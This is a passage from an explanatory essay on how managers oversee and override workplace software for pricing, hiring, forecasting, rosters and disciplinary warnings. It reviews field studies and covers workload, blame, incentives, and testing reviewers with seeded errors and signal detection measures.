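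INSEAD, a business school, describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. After two months the managers began to do so, mostly to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, and the chain lost significant sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. Participants in later laboratory experiments also tended to raise prices.

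Neither experiment involved rosters or warnings, so the size of the losses may not carry over. But in both, managers could have chosen to intervene only where they knew better, and they intervened in other cases too.

### Judging overrides from company records

When an employer hasn't run an experiment, researchers have to infer the quality of overrides from differences between managers. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, did this for 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gave applicants an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. They encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them decide whom to hire. The data cover about 91,000 hires by 445 recruiters after the firms introduced the test.

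Hoffman and colleagues count an exception when a recruiter hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after accounting for their applicants' ratings. They reason that if recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions would have made better hires.

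How long people stay matters to these firms because they pay for weeks of training and the median completed job lasts only 99 days. Among people who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. The gaps would probably have been larger if recruiters had hired at random, because they presumably picked the more promising yellows and reds. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that recruiters were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, based on hourly output data for about a quarter of the hires.

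The study's two findings differ in strength. Hires stayed about 15% longer on average with the test, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from NBER, the US research bureau that circulated the paper. Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places, Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires with and without it while adjusting for other changes. This comparison is reasonably good evidence that the test caused the improvement.

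The finding about exceptions is weaker because the recruiters decided when to make them. The data don't include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would appear to have overruled the test. The green applicants may also have been unusually poor in the months when recruiters made exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit both problems, but they couldn't rule them out as a randomised experiment would. The study also counts a worker who leaves after a month for a better job as a bad hire, even though she may be happy with the move.

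*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines in more detail why managers override. It studied clearance sales at the Spanish fashion chain Zara, where a program recommends price cuts. Before the program, each country's manager would usually cut a price if the remaining stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. The program instead looks for the prices that bring in the most revenue, even if some stock goes unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

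Zara then introduced the program elsewhere and let the country managers make the final decision. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries with franchises. When they disagreed, they more often chose a lower price than the program recommended. The program's median recommended price cut for a week was zero, while the managers' median cut was almost 20%.

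The managers still seemed to be trying to clear the shelves. In countries with Zara's own stores, the probability of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points for each additional week the stock was likely to last. Managers there also overrode more when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers overrode slightly less. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the first group fell back on an old shortcut to save effort, while the franchise managers left the extra work to the program. The researchers acknowledge that company data can't prove what anyone was thinking.

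Zara changed the screen twice. It first added a measure of the revenue each manager had achieved, which made no detectable difference to how often franchise managers followed the program. A year later it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to the change in countries with Zara's own stores.

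Managers of Zara's own stores are an imperfect comparison group because they had helped to design the changes, and Zara introduced each change everywhere at once. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call this result preliminary. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the program least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Part of that may be regression to the mean, because unusually high or low figures tend to move toward the average without any intervention.

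A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that managers got better at overriding. The study examines why managers depart from the recommendations, and its claim that following them is usually profitable relies on the pilot, so it can't identify which overrides made money.

### Adjusting retail forecasts

Forecasts are easier to study because the retailer can later compare both the original forecast and the manager's version with actual sales. In interviews reported in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), many people who work with forecasts said that adjusting them usually does more harm than good, partly because managers treat random variation as meaningful.

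The shop manager could easily do this. Suppose her program forecasts 96 customers for an hour, with a likely range of 80 to 115, and 85 come. The forecast was fine because 85 is within the range, so if she lowers the next one to 85, she is correcting an error that didn't happen. The interviewees also mentioned managers who are confused or angry when a forecast "turns out wrong" because they don't distinguish a single figure from a range.

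Other work is more favourable to overrides. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and a field study by Brau, Aloysius and Hofer. The field study has about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers consistently corrected forecast errors, lowering forecasts that were too high and raising those that were too low. They also interpreted a system's performance differently when the system was labelled "AI".

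A manager who adjusts a forecast in the right direction can still make it worse by adjusting too far. If the program forecasts 120 customers and 100 come, a manager who had lowered the forecast to 105 would have reduced the error from 20 to 5, but one who had lowered it to 70 would have increased the error to 30.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* uses data from a large retailer to show that managers' selective overrides improved forecasts when there was little past data or when conditions were very uncertain. Pressure from other people in the business and badly designed incentives could make overrides harmful.

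Managers may not override where it would help most. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) examined store managers who received automatic recommendations on when and how much stock to order. They delayed orders that the system recommended, rushed to place orders that it didn't, and inflated the quantities. They departed from the recommendations most when the system was most precise, and followed them more when it was least precise and their own judgement would have been most useful. The study calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that managers trust themselves with easy decisions and leave the hard ones to the system. A shop manager who followed this pattern would correct the roster on ordinary Saturdays and accept it on the day of the street market.

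The main studies support conclusions of different strength:

| | What the researchers compared | Finding | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon, Raman and Tamayo | Records from over 500 grocery stores | Overrides can raise labour productivity | Only as far as the analysis accounts for managers choosing when to override |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Profit effects of discretion in a field experiment | Profitability fell 5.77%, but rose for growing products | Yes, for this retailer |
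| Hoffman and colleagues, on the test | Hires before and after each location introduced it | People stayed about 15% longer | Probably |
| Hoffman and colleagues, on exceptions | Recruiters who made more or fewer exceptions | More exceptions went with shorter stays | Only under two assumptions |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, on the screen | Franchises and Zara's own stores, before and after | About 9.5 points more acceptance | Suggestive only |

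### What good overrides have in common

Local knowledge explains much of the difference between these results. A store manager can learn about a street market before it affects any sales record. Zara's country managers had to set hundreds of prices a week, and the program also used the sales and stock figures in their reports. They could still know about a local holiday or a passing fashion, but most of their overrides probably added little new information. The recruiters met applicants, but a recruiter can feel well informed after an interview without having learned much about what makes people stay. They were also unlikely to manage anyone's daily work, so they may have had a poor idea of what does.

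Managers also need feedback to learn which of their hunches are right. The shop manager can check a hunch about Saturday's customers that same day. A recruiter may wait months to see whether someone stays, and he never learns how the green applicant he rejected would have done. A supervisor who cancels a warning gets even less feedback, because no later event will prove whether the worker deserved it. Zara's experience suggests that the form of the feedback also matters, since its managers seemed to respond to a revenue figure only once they could see last year's beside it.

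Good incentives don't guarantee good overrides. Zara linked its managers' pay to the revenue they generated, which the program also tried to maximise, but they still rejected between 39% and 54% of its prices and relied on an old rule instead. Bad incentives can do harm even when managers are well informed, because a manager under pressure to meet a target may change a forecast they know is right.

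Managers have the clearest advantage over the software in new situations. Growing products, short sales histories and uncertain conditions all leave the software with less to learn from. But the manager also has less experience to draw on, so a specific fact about the situation helps her, rather than a general feeling for the business. For example, "The school is closed on Friday" is a better reason to change a roster than "Fridays have felt busy lately".

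### Limiting discretion to where it has worked

An employer could allow overrides only where they have proved accurate. In the invented shop, letting the manager override the software only on event days would raise the gain from £500 to £1,200. The car-parts retailer could have let its merchants overrule the tool only on growing products.

*The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) describes a version of this for retail forecasts during the pandemic. It compares the overrides' errors with the system's to find out where to override more and where to leave the system alone. An override stays fixed while the system's forecast keeps changing, so forecasters also need rules for removing old ones. For example, they return a product to the system once the system's forecast has caught up with the override. They reapply the rules every week. A shop could likewise delete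 its market-day corrections once the program had learned the pattern.

This is a sensible way to manage forecasts, but it needs more data than one manager produces. Suppose the shop manager's event-day overrides are right 60% of the time in the long run, well above the 40% needed to break even. If the employer judges her on ten overrides, there is about a 17% chance that four or fewer will be right and she will lose her discretion through bad luck. A colleague who is right only 30% of the time has a 15% chance of getting five or more right and keeping his discretion. Combining many managers' results gives a more reliable average but hides the differences between them.

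Limiting the size of overrides is also difficult, because an employer can't assume that a limit that works at another business will work at its own. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research by Tan and Staats in which departures from a policy helped only if they were small, and research by Fildes and colleagues in which they helped only if they were large.

Managers also lack a track record in new situations, where they may be most useful. When the town holds its first street market, nobody has evidence of how well the manager corrects forecasts for such events. If the employer allows overrides only in categories where they have already improved decisions, she has to leave the roster short-staffed, and the employer never collects the evidence it would need to change the rule. The employer could instead allow overrides in new situations by default, ask managers what fact each one is based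 on, and review the results later. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* recommends keeping such records and notes that little research has examined when managers' corrections help.

The proposal has a more basic flaw when applied to warnings. The employer can check a forecast against customer numbers, but it has no similar figure for whether a warning was fair. If it uses the worker's later scores instead, it will judge the supervisor by the measure he was supposed to question. A worker whose job includes training colleagues will keep scoring badly, so every warning he cancels for her will look like a mistake.

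### What profit and accuracy leave out

These studies measure profit, revenue, productivity, forecast errors and how long people stay. They don't test whether overrides treat workers fairly, and a supervisor can make accurate overrides while treating workers unfairly. Suppose the software proposes undeserved warnings for six workers, and the supervisor cancels only the three that would have gone to his friends. All three overrides are right, so q is 100%, but the other three workers still receive undeserved warnings. To detect this favoritism, the employer has to check who benefited from the overrides and review the cases the supervisor left alone as well as those he changed.

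The break-even rule can also miss effects on workers' health. If the shop manager gives someone a later start after a late finish, the roster may cost more without raising sales, so the override would be wrong under the rule unless g includes the worker's rest. The employer may eventually benefit from lower absence, but a study of one week's sales won't detect that.

Better schedules for workers can also benefit the business. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* describes an experiment in which some stores adopted better scheduling practices and others did not. The changes improved workers' schedules. Productivity also rose by 5.1%, with 3.3% more sales and 1.8% lower labour costs. This estimate covers all the stores assigned to the changes, whether or not they fully carried them out. The result is a good reason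 to doubt that managers have to choose between productivity and decent schedules, but the experiment tested a package of practices rather than overrides. Where productivity and workers' rest do conflict, the employer still has to decide how to weigh them.

Removing managers' discretion also changes their relationship with workers. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that workers and managers found that AI systems coordinating their work made compliance the default and deviation difficult. The systems also displaced conversations in which people used to raise concerns and learn how things were done. One participant missed the connections with managers and colleagues "because there is so much less interaction". These are personal accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is. But when a supervisor can't change a warning, the supervisor and the worker have little reason to discuss what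 happened.

The law also limits the proposal. California's SB 947, the UK's safeguards for automated decisions and the EU's Platform Work Directive each give a person a role in some decisions about discipline or dismissal, and none makes that role depend on the person's past accuracy.

An employer could reasonably object that a right to a human decision is of little use if the human decides badly. The recruiters Hoffman and colleagues studied had full discretion, and some applicants may have lost jobs to people whom a biased recruiter liked better. Because protecting discretion can also protect prejudice, there is a strong reason to check who gains and who loses from overrides, but it doesn't follow that the software should make the final decision.

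An employer can restrict managers' routine adjustments to demand forecasts if they have repeatedly made the forecasts worse, as long as managers can still report new facts and protect workers' rest. But a supervisor should keep the power to cancel warnings, whatever his record. If he often gets these decisions wrong, the employer can give him better information, more time or a second reviewer. If the employer took the power away instead, the next worker warned because of a faulty scanner would have to wait for an appeal with the warning already on her file.

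## Time, incentives and responsibility around the manager

A supervisor with the power to cancel a warning also needs enough time to find out whether he should, and the freedom to cancel it without getting into trouble. His employer determines both through the staffing plan, the labour budget, the bonus scheme and the way senior managers react when something goes wrong. A good review screen can't make up for a lack of either.

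### Eighteen hours of checks and three hours to do them

Suppose the software in a large warehouse flags 90 workers a week, and a proper check takes 12 minutes per worker, including a talk with them. Checking all 90 would take 18 hours. The supervisor, who also runs the shift, has three hours a week for these checks, or two minutes per case.

That is too short for the talk. Even if a better screen cut each check from 12 minutes to nine, the list would still take 13.5 hours.

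He can't catch up later either. If he checks 15 cases properly each week and leaves the other 75 pending, after four weeks he will have 300 unchecked cases, which would take 60 hours to check. The number of flags may also rise just when supervisors are busiest. Amazon workers told Cheon and Erickson that their target rates go up in peak season, and higher targets tend to produce more flags.

The employer has three ways to make the work fit the time:

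| | What changes | Review time per week | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags | The software flags 15 workers instead of 90 | 3 hours | Some real problems go unnoticed |
| More reviewers | Six supervisors spend three hours each | 18 hours | The employer pays for 15 more hours |
| No automatic consequence | The supervisor checks 15 cases and the other 75 flags lapse | 3 hours | Someone has to choose which 15 |

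The easiest flags to remove are those the software should never have raised. If 30 of the 90 workers had logged training hours or a known scanner fault, the program could correct or withhold their scores before raising any flags, which would leave 60 flags. If the employer then flagged only people who fell below the threshold two weeks running, perhaps 30 would remain. Checking those would take six hours, so two supervisors could check them all.

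Extra reviewers may cost less than the employer expects. At £25 an hour, 15 extra hours of review a week cost £375, or £19,500 a year. But a reviewer from another shift won't know the workers, so he depends more on talking to them.

Letting unreviewed flags lapse protects workers only if the flags are deleted. If the software keeps them and treats three in a row as a pattern, an unchecked flag still counts against the worker. The supervisor might also spend his three hours on the people he likes least, so the employer should set the order of review, for example by how much each worker stands to lose. An employer may dislike seeing 75 flags lapse every week, but it set the threshold and the supervisor's hours, which the supervisor cannot change.

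### What Gap's managers could not override

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, by Williams, Lambert and colleagues, describes the scheduling experiment that raised retail productivity by 5.1% at the clothing chain Gap. The researchers interviewed store managers every two weeks while it ran. Between November 2015 and August 2016, 19 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas adopted new scheduling practices and nine did not. The researchers assigned 25 of the 28 stores at random. The other three had tested the practices beforehand and kept them.

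All Gap stores already had to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which a store can cancel a few hours before they start. In the 19 stores, managers also tried to keep shift times the same from day to day, give each worker similar shifts from week to week, and offer a core group at least 20 hours. Workers could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of the stores received extra staff hours that didn't count against their budgets.

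Gap didn't change its scheduling software for the experiment, so managers who wanted stable shifts had to override it, and they overrode part or all of a schedule more than half the time. The 5.1% comes from *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the later journal article on the experiment. The first report put the rise in median sales at 7%, but the article's peer-reviewed figure of 3.3% is safer. The stores changed several things at once, so the result shows that heavy overriding is compatible with better business results, but not how much the overrides contributed.

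The managers had good reasons to change the schedules. The software did not account for skill, so it might put three people on a shift, none of whom was good at the till. It also made last week's schedule hard to reuse. One manager wished it would keep track of who worked best where. Stable shifts reduced this work, and the manager of a medium-sized store reported spending an hour and a half on the schedule instead of three to four hours. Companies typically don't track this time, so head office could not see how much of it the software was wasting.

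Managers could change any shift but not the total number of hours. Head office set each store's budget from a sales forecast, and a store that exceeded it appeared in red in an email to the whole district. One manager described "such a panic every week" about staying within the limit. Williams and colleagues also cite a study of another retailer in which 83% of managers called staying within their hours very important, compared with 60% for having the right mix of skills. If the invented shop manager worked under such a system, she could easily add a fourth person on the day of the street market, but the whole district would then see her store in red.

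Head office also made decisions that upset schedules after managers had published them. Managers named three kinds:

- Deliveries changed in size or date. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11.
- Promotions changed at short notice. One manager had to redo the shop window three times in a week.
- Senior executives announced or moved visits. One manager had four days' notice of a visit and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare, and another spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never took place.

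One manager said of the effort that went into visits, "This isn't a museum." A typical part-timer at Gap worked about 15 hours a week, so 100 to 150 hours is a week's work for seven to ten part-timers.

Changes in the number of customers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours at Gap, though retailers often blame customers for unstable schedules. Head office didn't necessarily cause the other 70%, because workers also fall ill or change their plans, and managers may prefer to blame their superiors. But store managers don't decide when promotions start or deliveries arrive. Even in weeks when stores followed the new practices, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes from the published time, compared with 46% in other weeks.

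Some managers hid the problem by doing the work themselves. One came in at 2 a.m. to handle a delivery, unable to ask the staff to do it. Williams and colleagues suggest that the effort put into visits may also give executives the false impression that stores can run well on very few hours.

Workers' schedules may not become more predictable when head office asks for better schedules without supporting the managers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* summarises another experiment, at a women's clothing chain. Some stores, chosen at random, posted four weeks of schedules at the start of each month, while the rest posted one week at a time. Managers complied as best they could, but workers in the two groups found their schedules equally predictable.

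One reason was that workers still had only a few days' notice of the first shifts of the month. Managers also kept changing the schedules, often because they learned late about a sale or a delivery. Head office gave them no time for scheduling and sometimes sent the labour budget late. High staff turnover added to the problem, and one manager filled shifts with "new hire", hoping to recruit someone by then. Lambert and Jarpe worked on both experiments, so the similar findings don't come from independent teams. But the complaints are specific enough for an employer to check against its own emails and delivery records.

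Head office could start by adding hours to a store's budget when it makes late changes. If a visit takes 100 hours to prepare, the store's budget for that week should rise by 100 hours. Executives would then see how much work a visit takes, and the shop manager wouldn't have to take the hours from a busy Saturday.

### Discretion at Brookdale and Amazon

Brookdale Senior Living, the largest provider of assisted living in the United States, uses a program called Service Alignment to help determine how many staff a home needs. In April 2024, responding to press criticism that the program underestimated staffing needs, a spokesperson told the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living that the program guides decisions and sets no maximum, and that local leaders have "autonomy and discretion to adjust staffing levels". Brookdale also said the examples in the press were unrepresentative and left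 out important facts.

Residents in California have made a related allegation in court, that Brookdale staffs its homes by corporate procedures that aren't reasonably designed to provide enough people (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stiner v Brookdale Order re Class Certification*, 2023). Brookdale disputes this. The court let only part of the case proceed as a class action, and *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities* (2023), a note by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, lists it as a staffing case in which the court refused certification. The ruling concerned who could sue together and didn't settle whether the homes had too few staff.

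Even if Brookdale's statement is entirely accurate, it doesn't show how much freedom a local leader has in practice. She may be able to enter a higher number but have no money to pay for the extra person, or she may have to justify every increase to a regional manager. Readers would need to know how often leaders staffed above the recommendation, whether their budgets rose to cover it, and what happened to their bonuses and careers afterwards. An employer that describes its software as guidance should be able to produce those figures.

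At Amazon, managers seem to have had real power over the record, but some workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed said managers used it to improve their own throughput figures. If so, their own targets led managers to protect themselves with a power they could have used to protect workers. We can't tell from the workers' accounts what those targets were.

### When approving is the safer choice

Some employers measure how closely managers follow the software. Here, a schedule-adherence target is the share of recommended shifts that a manager must leave unchanged. Suppose a shop has 80 shifts a week and a target of 95%, so the manager may change four. Two people call in sick on Monday and she replaces them. She then moves a worker from Tuesday to Saturday, which counts as two more changes, one for each day. If she replaces anyone else who falls ill that week, she'll miss the target.

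The shop manager can learn from this to accept a bad roster early in the week and save her changes in case she needs them later. Head office may then see her 95% acceptance rate and conclude that the software works well. A target for how few recommendations managers change has the same flaw as a quota of overrides, because both lead her to focus on the number of changes instead of whether each one is needed. Head office could at least exclude from the count any changes caused by illness, worker requests and its own late decisions.

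Blame can have the same effect without any formal target. If the supervisor approves an undeserved warning, he can point to the score. If he rejects a deserved one and the worker later causes an expensive mistake, his manager will ask why he overruled the system. Suppose the first error would cost him one unit of trouble and the second nine. If he thinks only of himself, he will reject a warning when:

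chance that it is undeserved × 1 > chance that it is deserved × 9

This is true only if he is more than 90% sure that the warning is undeserved. In the earlier invented example, which counted the worker's losses as well as the employer's, cancelling was worthwhile if the chance that the warning was undeserved was above about 14%. When the chance is between those two figures, the choice that is safest for him is worse for everyone else. He might approve a warning even though he thinks there is a 60% chance that it is undeserved.

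Better information won't help a supervisor much if he already suspects that the warning is wrong. The employer has to change the consequences he faces for his decision. It could punish wrong approvals as heavily as wrong rejections, but a frightened supervisor might then pass every difficult case to someone else. It's probably better to judge him by whether he looked at the evidence and gave a reason that fits it, even if the decision turns out badly. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects overseers from punishment for overriding, but most supervisors have only their employer's promise that they won't be punished.

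### Who should answer for a wrong warning

Suppose the supervisor with 90 cases approves a warning in two minutes, and the scanner turns out to have been broken. His name is on the approval, so the personnel department disciplines him for carelessness, and nobody asks why he had only two minutes to review the case.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, although he had little control over it. He protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Faas and colleagues similarly warn that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence.

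A fairer approach is to ask who could have prevented the error with the information, time and authority they had:

| What went wrong | Who answers for it | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| The program drops some scans because of a coding error | Vendor | Fix the error, tell every customer and help recalculate scores |
| The threshold produces 90 cases for three hours of review | Head office | Withdraw the unchecked warnings, then reduce the flags or add time |
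| Technicians knew of the scanner fault but no one entered it in the program | Head office, unless it had given a named person that task | Correct the scores and link the repair log to the program |
| The supervisor had the time and the evidence but didn't look | Supervisor | Correct the decision and explain it to the worker |

Several people can be responsible for one warning. A vendor's coding error doesn't excuse a supervisor who saw the missing scans and ignored them.

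The worker shouldn't have to work out who was at fault. Her employer chose the software and issued the warning, so it should put the matter right with her first and then recover its costs from the vendor if the contract allows. A large chain can insist that the contract require the vendor to report faults promptly and keep a record of each version of the formula. A small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, which is a reason to prefer a simple score it can check itself.

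Responsibility can move up to head office only if head office knows about the problem. The supervisor could have a reason code for "not enough time to check", which would stop the warning and send the case to a named person at head office. He could also use the code to avoid every awkward conversation, but the employer can guard against this by comparing his record with his hours. If he checked 15 cases in the three hours he had, head office is responsible for the other 75, but he would have to explain why if he checked only four.

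Unclear accountability was managers' most common concern in the OECD's survey. Dividing up responsibility in advance won't prevent every dispute, but it makes it harder for head office to claim after an error that the supervisor was responsible.

### Why reviewers doubt that their work matters

A supervisor may have the time and feel safe, yet still doubt that his reviews change anything. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who had this doubt about their comments on an AI learning assistant that served 159 students in a statistics course. After the first workshop, the researchers added five features to the review screen and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

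| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them choose conversations, for example by length | Valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let them show a conversation to other tutors | Felt a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their reviews | Found it useful but wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Let them put a case aside | Rarely discussed it, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
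| Student messages | Let them write to the student | Some could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | Told it to shorten explanations and give less away in hints | Saw more purpose in the work and wanted regular updates |

All but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery, meaning how well they understood the task and their effect on it, at the second workshop than at the first. However, ratings of how sociable the work was stayed the same or fell for all but one, even though the tutors had praised the sharing feature. Eight people are too few for these ratings to support any statistical conclusion.

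The tutors continued to doubt that their comments mattered, with good reason. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the team used them to change the assistant only once. A clearer interface could not have shown the tutors a steady effect, because there was none. Faas and colleagues conclude that the tutors lacked a sense of impact because of the oversight arrangement rather than the interface.

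The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can help people discuss a standard but can't set it for them. A warehouse has the same problem if one supervisor accepts a family emergency as a reason for a slow afternoon and another doesn't. Someone with authority has to set the rule, or workers' treatment will depend on who reviews them.

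These findings apply only partly to managers. The tutors were students who reviewed conversations after they had ended, and none of their decisions could lead to someone losing a job. They used the new screen for only about three weeks, and their studies became more demanding towards the end of term, which may have affected how they felt about the work. Supervisors also see some of their impact directly, because a warning they reject doesn't go out.

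His other corrections are more like the tutors' comments. When he reports that the score punishes people for training colleagues, he depends on someone else to change the formula. If he reports it every week and hears nothing, he will probably stop. A short reply would help, such as "We now exclude training hours, and this changed 14 scores last month." If head office decides against a change, it should tell him so and explain why. But it has to act on some reports, since polite replies soon become meaningless if the scores never improve.

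### Losing the skill to disagree

A manager who only approves rosters may gradually forget how to build one, and then struggle to spot problems in the software's rosters. Direct evidence about managers is scarce. Faas and colleagues cite Ehsan and colleagues' year-long study of AI in radiation oncology and interviews with software developers who oversee AI agents, both of which discuss harm to people's mastery and autonomy at work. But mastery in this research includes understanding one's role and getting feedback, so a decline in it doesn't prove that someone has become worse at the job.

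Practice alone didn't seem to make the tutors feel more capable. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one reported a rise in mastery, and some reported a fall. Nobody tested whether the tutors had become worse at spotting poor teaching.

Several tutors liked the work because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk that such reviewers come to judge the system by ideas they learned from it. The same could happen to a supervisor who knows his team mainly from a dashboard. A new supervisor has no earlier skill to fall back on, so an employer could have him do the work himself for a while and review some cases with an experienced colleague before he sees any scores.

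The simplest remedy for the shop manager is practice. Once a month she could draft the coming week's roster herself before opening the software's version, and then compare the two. She needn't publish her draft, so a bad one would harm nobody. This might take three to four hours, the time one Gap manager used to need for a schedule. It has to come out of her paid hours, because if the employer expects her to do it on top of her other work, she will copy the software's roster and change a few names.

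Experienced managers can also put what they know into a form that others can use. At Gap, one manager who went away for two weeks left a deputy the stable core schedule to build on. The deputy still had to fill in the rest, but he could start from decisions made by someone who knew the staff. This protects a store when a manager leaves, though the schedule will need revising as people's lives and the store's customers change.

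## Testing whether oversight works

An employer can give its supervisors time, evidence and protection from blame and still not know whether they catch the software's mistakes. The most direct way to find out is to give them recommendations for which the employer already knows the correct answer. Some of these contain a mistake inserted on purpose, called a seeded error.

### Three supervisors and 20 seeded errors

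In a hypothetical test, three warehouse supervisors each review the same 200 proposed warnings. The employer has checked that 180 are deserved and has planted errors in the other 20. Anna looks into the warnings and rejects 24. Ben also rejects 24 but picks them at random, so his figures are averages. Chloe looks into the warnings as Anna does but rejects 45.

| | Anna | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
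| Undeserved warnings rejected (of 20) | 15 | 2.4 | 18 |
| Deserved warnings rejected (of 180) | 9 | 21.6 | 27 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% | 22.5% |
| Hit rate | 75% | 12% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Wrong decisions left (20 with no review) | 14 | 39.2 | 29 |

Anna and Ben override the software at the same rate, but Anna improves on its decisions while Ben nearly doubles its mistakes. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a supervisor overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the supervisor overrides. An employer needs to measure both, because a supervisor who rejected every recommendation would have a hit rate of 100%.

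Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two. Each case leaves a supervisor more or less suspicious. Undeserved warnings tend to look more suspicious than deserved ones, but the two kinds overlap, and the supervisor rejects any warning that looks suspicious enough. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two kinds look to her on average:

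d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0. Anna's d′ is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. Ben's two rates are equal, so his d′ is 0. The formula assumes suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case, which is only roughly true of real people.

Chloe can tell deserved warnings from undeserved ones as well as Anna can, but she rejects a warning on less suspicion. How readily someone rejects warnings is called response bias. Whether Chloe's is a fault depends on what mistakes cost. She catches three more undeserved warnings than Anna and wrongly cancels 18 more deserved ones. In the earlier invented example, a right cancellation saved the employer £60 and a wrong one cost it £40, so Chloe would cost her employer £540 more than Anna. With the worker's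 lost bonus included, the figures were £360 and £60, so the savings from Chloe's extra right cancellations would equal the losses from her extra wrong ones.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this theory to human oversight. They argue that oversight can be effective only if people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity and response bias separately, which matters when an employer decides what to fix. A supervisor who can't read a scan log has low sensitivity and may need training or a better screen. If he reads it well but fears blame for rejecting a deserved warning, his sensitivity may be fine, and the employer has to change how it treats mistakes.

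When sensitivity is low, *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests also asking whether the supervisor had the relevant information, noticed it, and interpreted it correctly. If the screen never showed the scanner fault, nobody should blame him for missing it. If he saw the gap in the scans and took it for idle time, he needs an explanation of what scanner faults look like.

Employers can also use such tests to compare screen designs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. What they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

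### Planting errors without harming anyone

Airport security already tests whether human oversight works. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. For decisions about people, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests a similar test, recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice.

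A warehouse supervisor is harder to test than a luggage screener because he knows his team and would spot an invented worker at once. The employer could use real past cases from another site, with names removed and four hours of scans deleted, but this would test only how well he reads records, because he couldn't use what he knows about his own team, such as who trained whom last week. If the employer planted a false score for someone on his team, he might unfairly confront her about it. Past cases from another site are therefore safer, and the software must hold back any test warning he approves.

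Oversight of rosters is easier to test, because a draft affects nobody until the manager publishes it. The employer could remove next Saturday's street market from the program's list of events, see whether the shop manager notices, and restore it before the roster goes out.

A seeded error should count as caught only if the correction takes effect. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager sees immediately that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change it in the system, so the false alert would stay on that employee's file.

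The number of seeds matters too. In the invented test, one warning in ten is undeserved. If only one in 50 is undeserved in normal work and Anna's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, she would reject three undeserved warnings and about ten deserved ones out of every 200. Most of her overrides would be wrong, even though she judges cases as well as before. Her rates may also get worse because, as the EDPS notes, people become less vigilant when errors are rare. A test with many planted errors can therefore make supervisors look more alert than they normally are.

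The Dutch authority also suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. Unlike seeded errors, these cases let the employer measure how well reviewers decide on their own. Anna leaves fewer mistakes than the software makes by itself, but if she would make only ten without seeing its scores, the employer would do better not to show her the scores.

### Finding the right answer when nobody planted the error

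Tests use a small set of prepared cases. To judge a supervisor's everyday decisions, the employer has to find out afterwards which warnings were deserved, and each way of doing so has a weakness.

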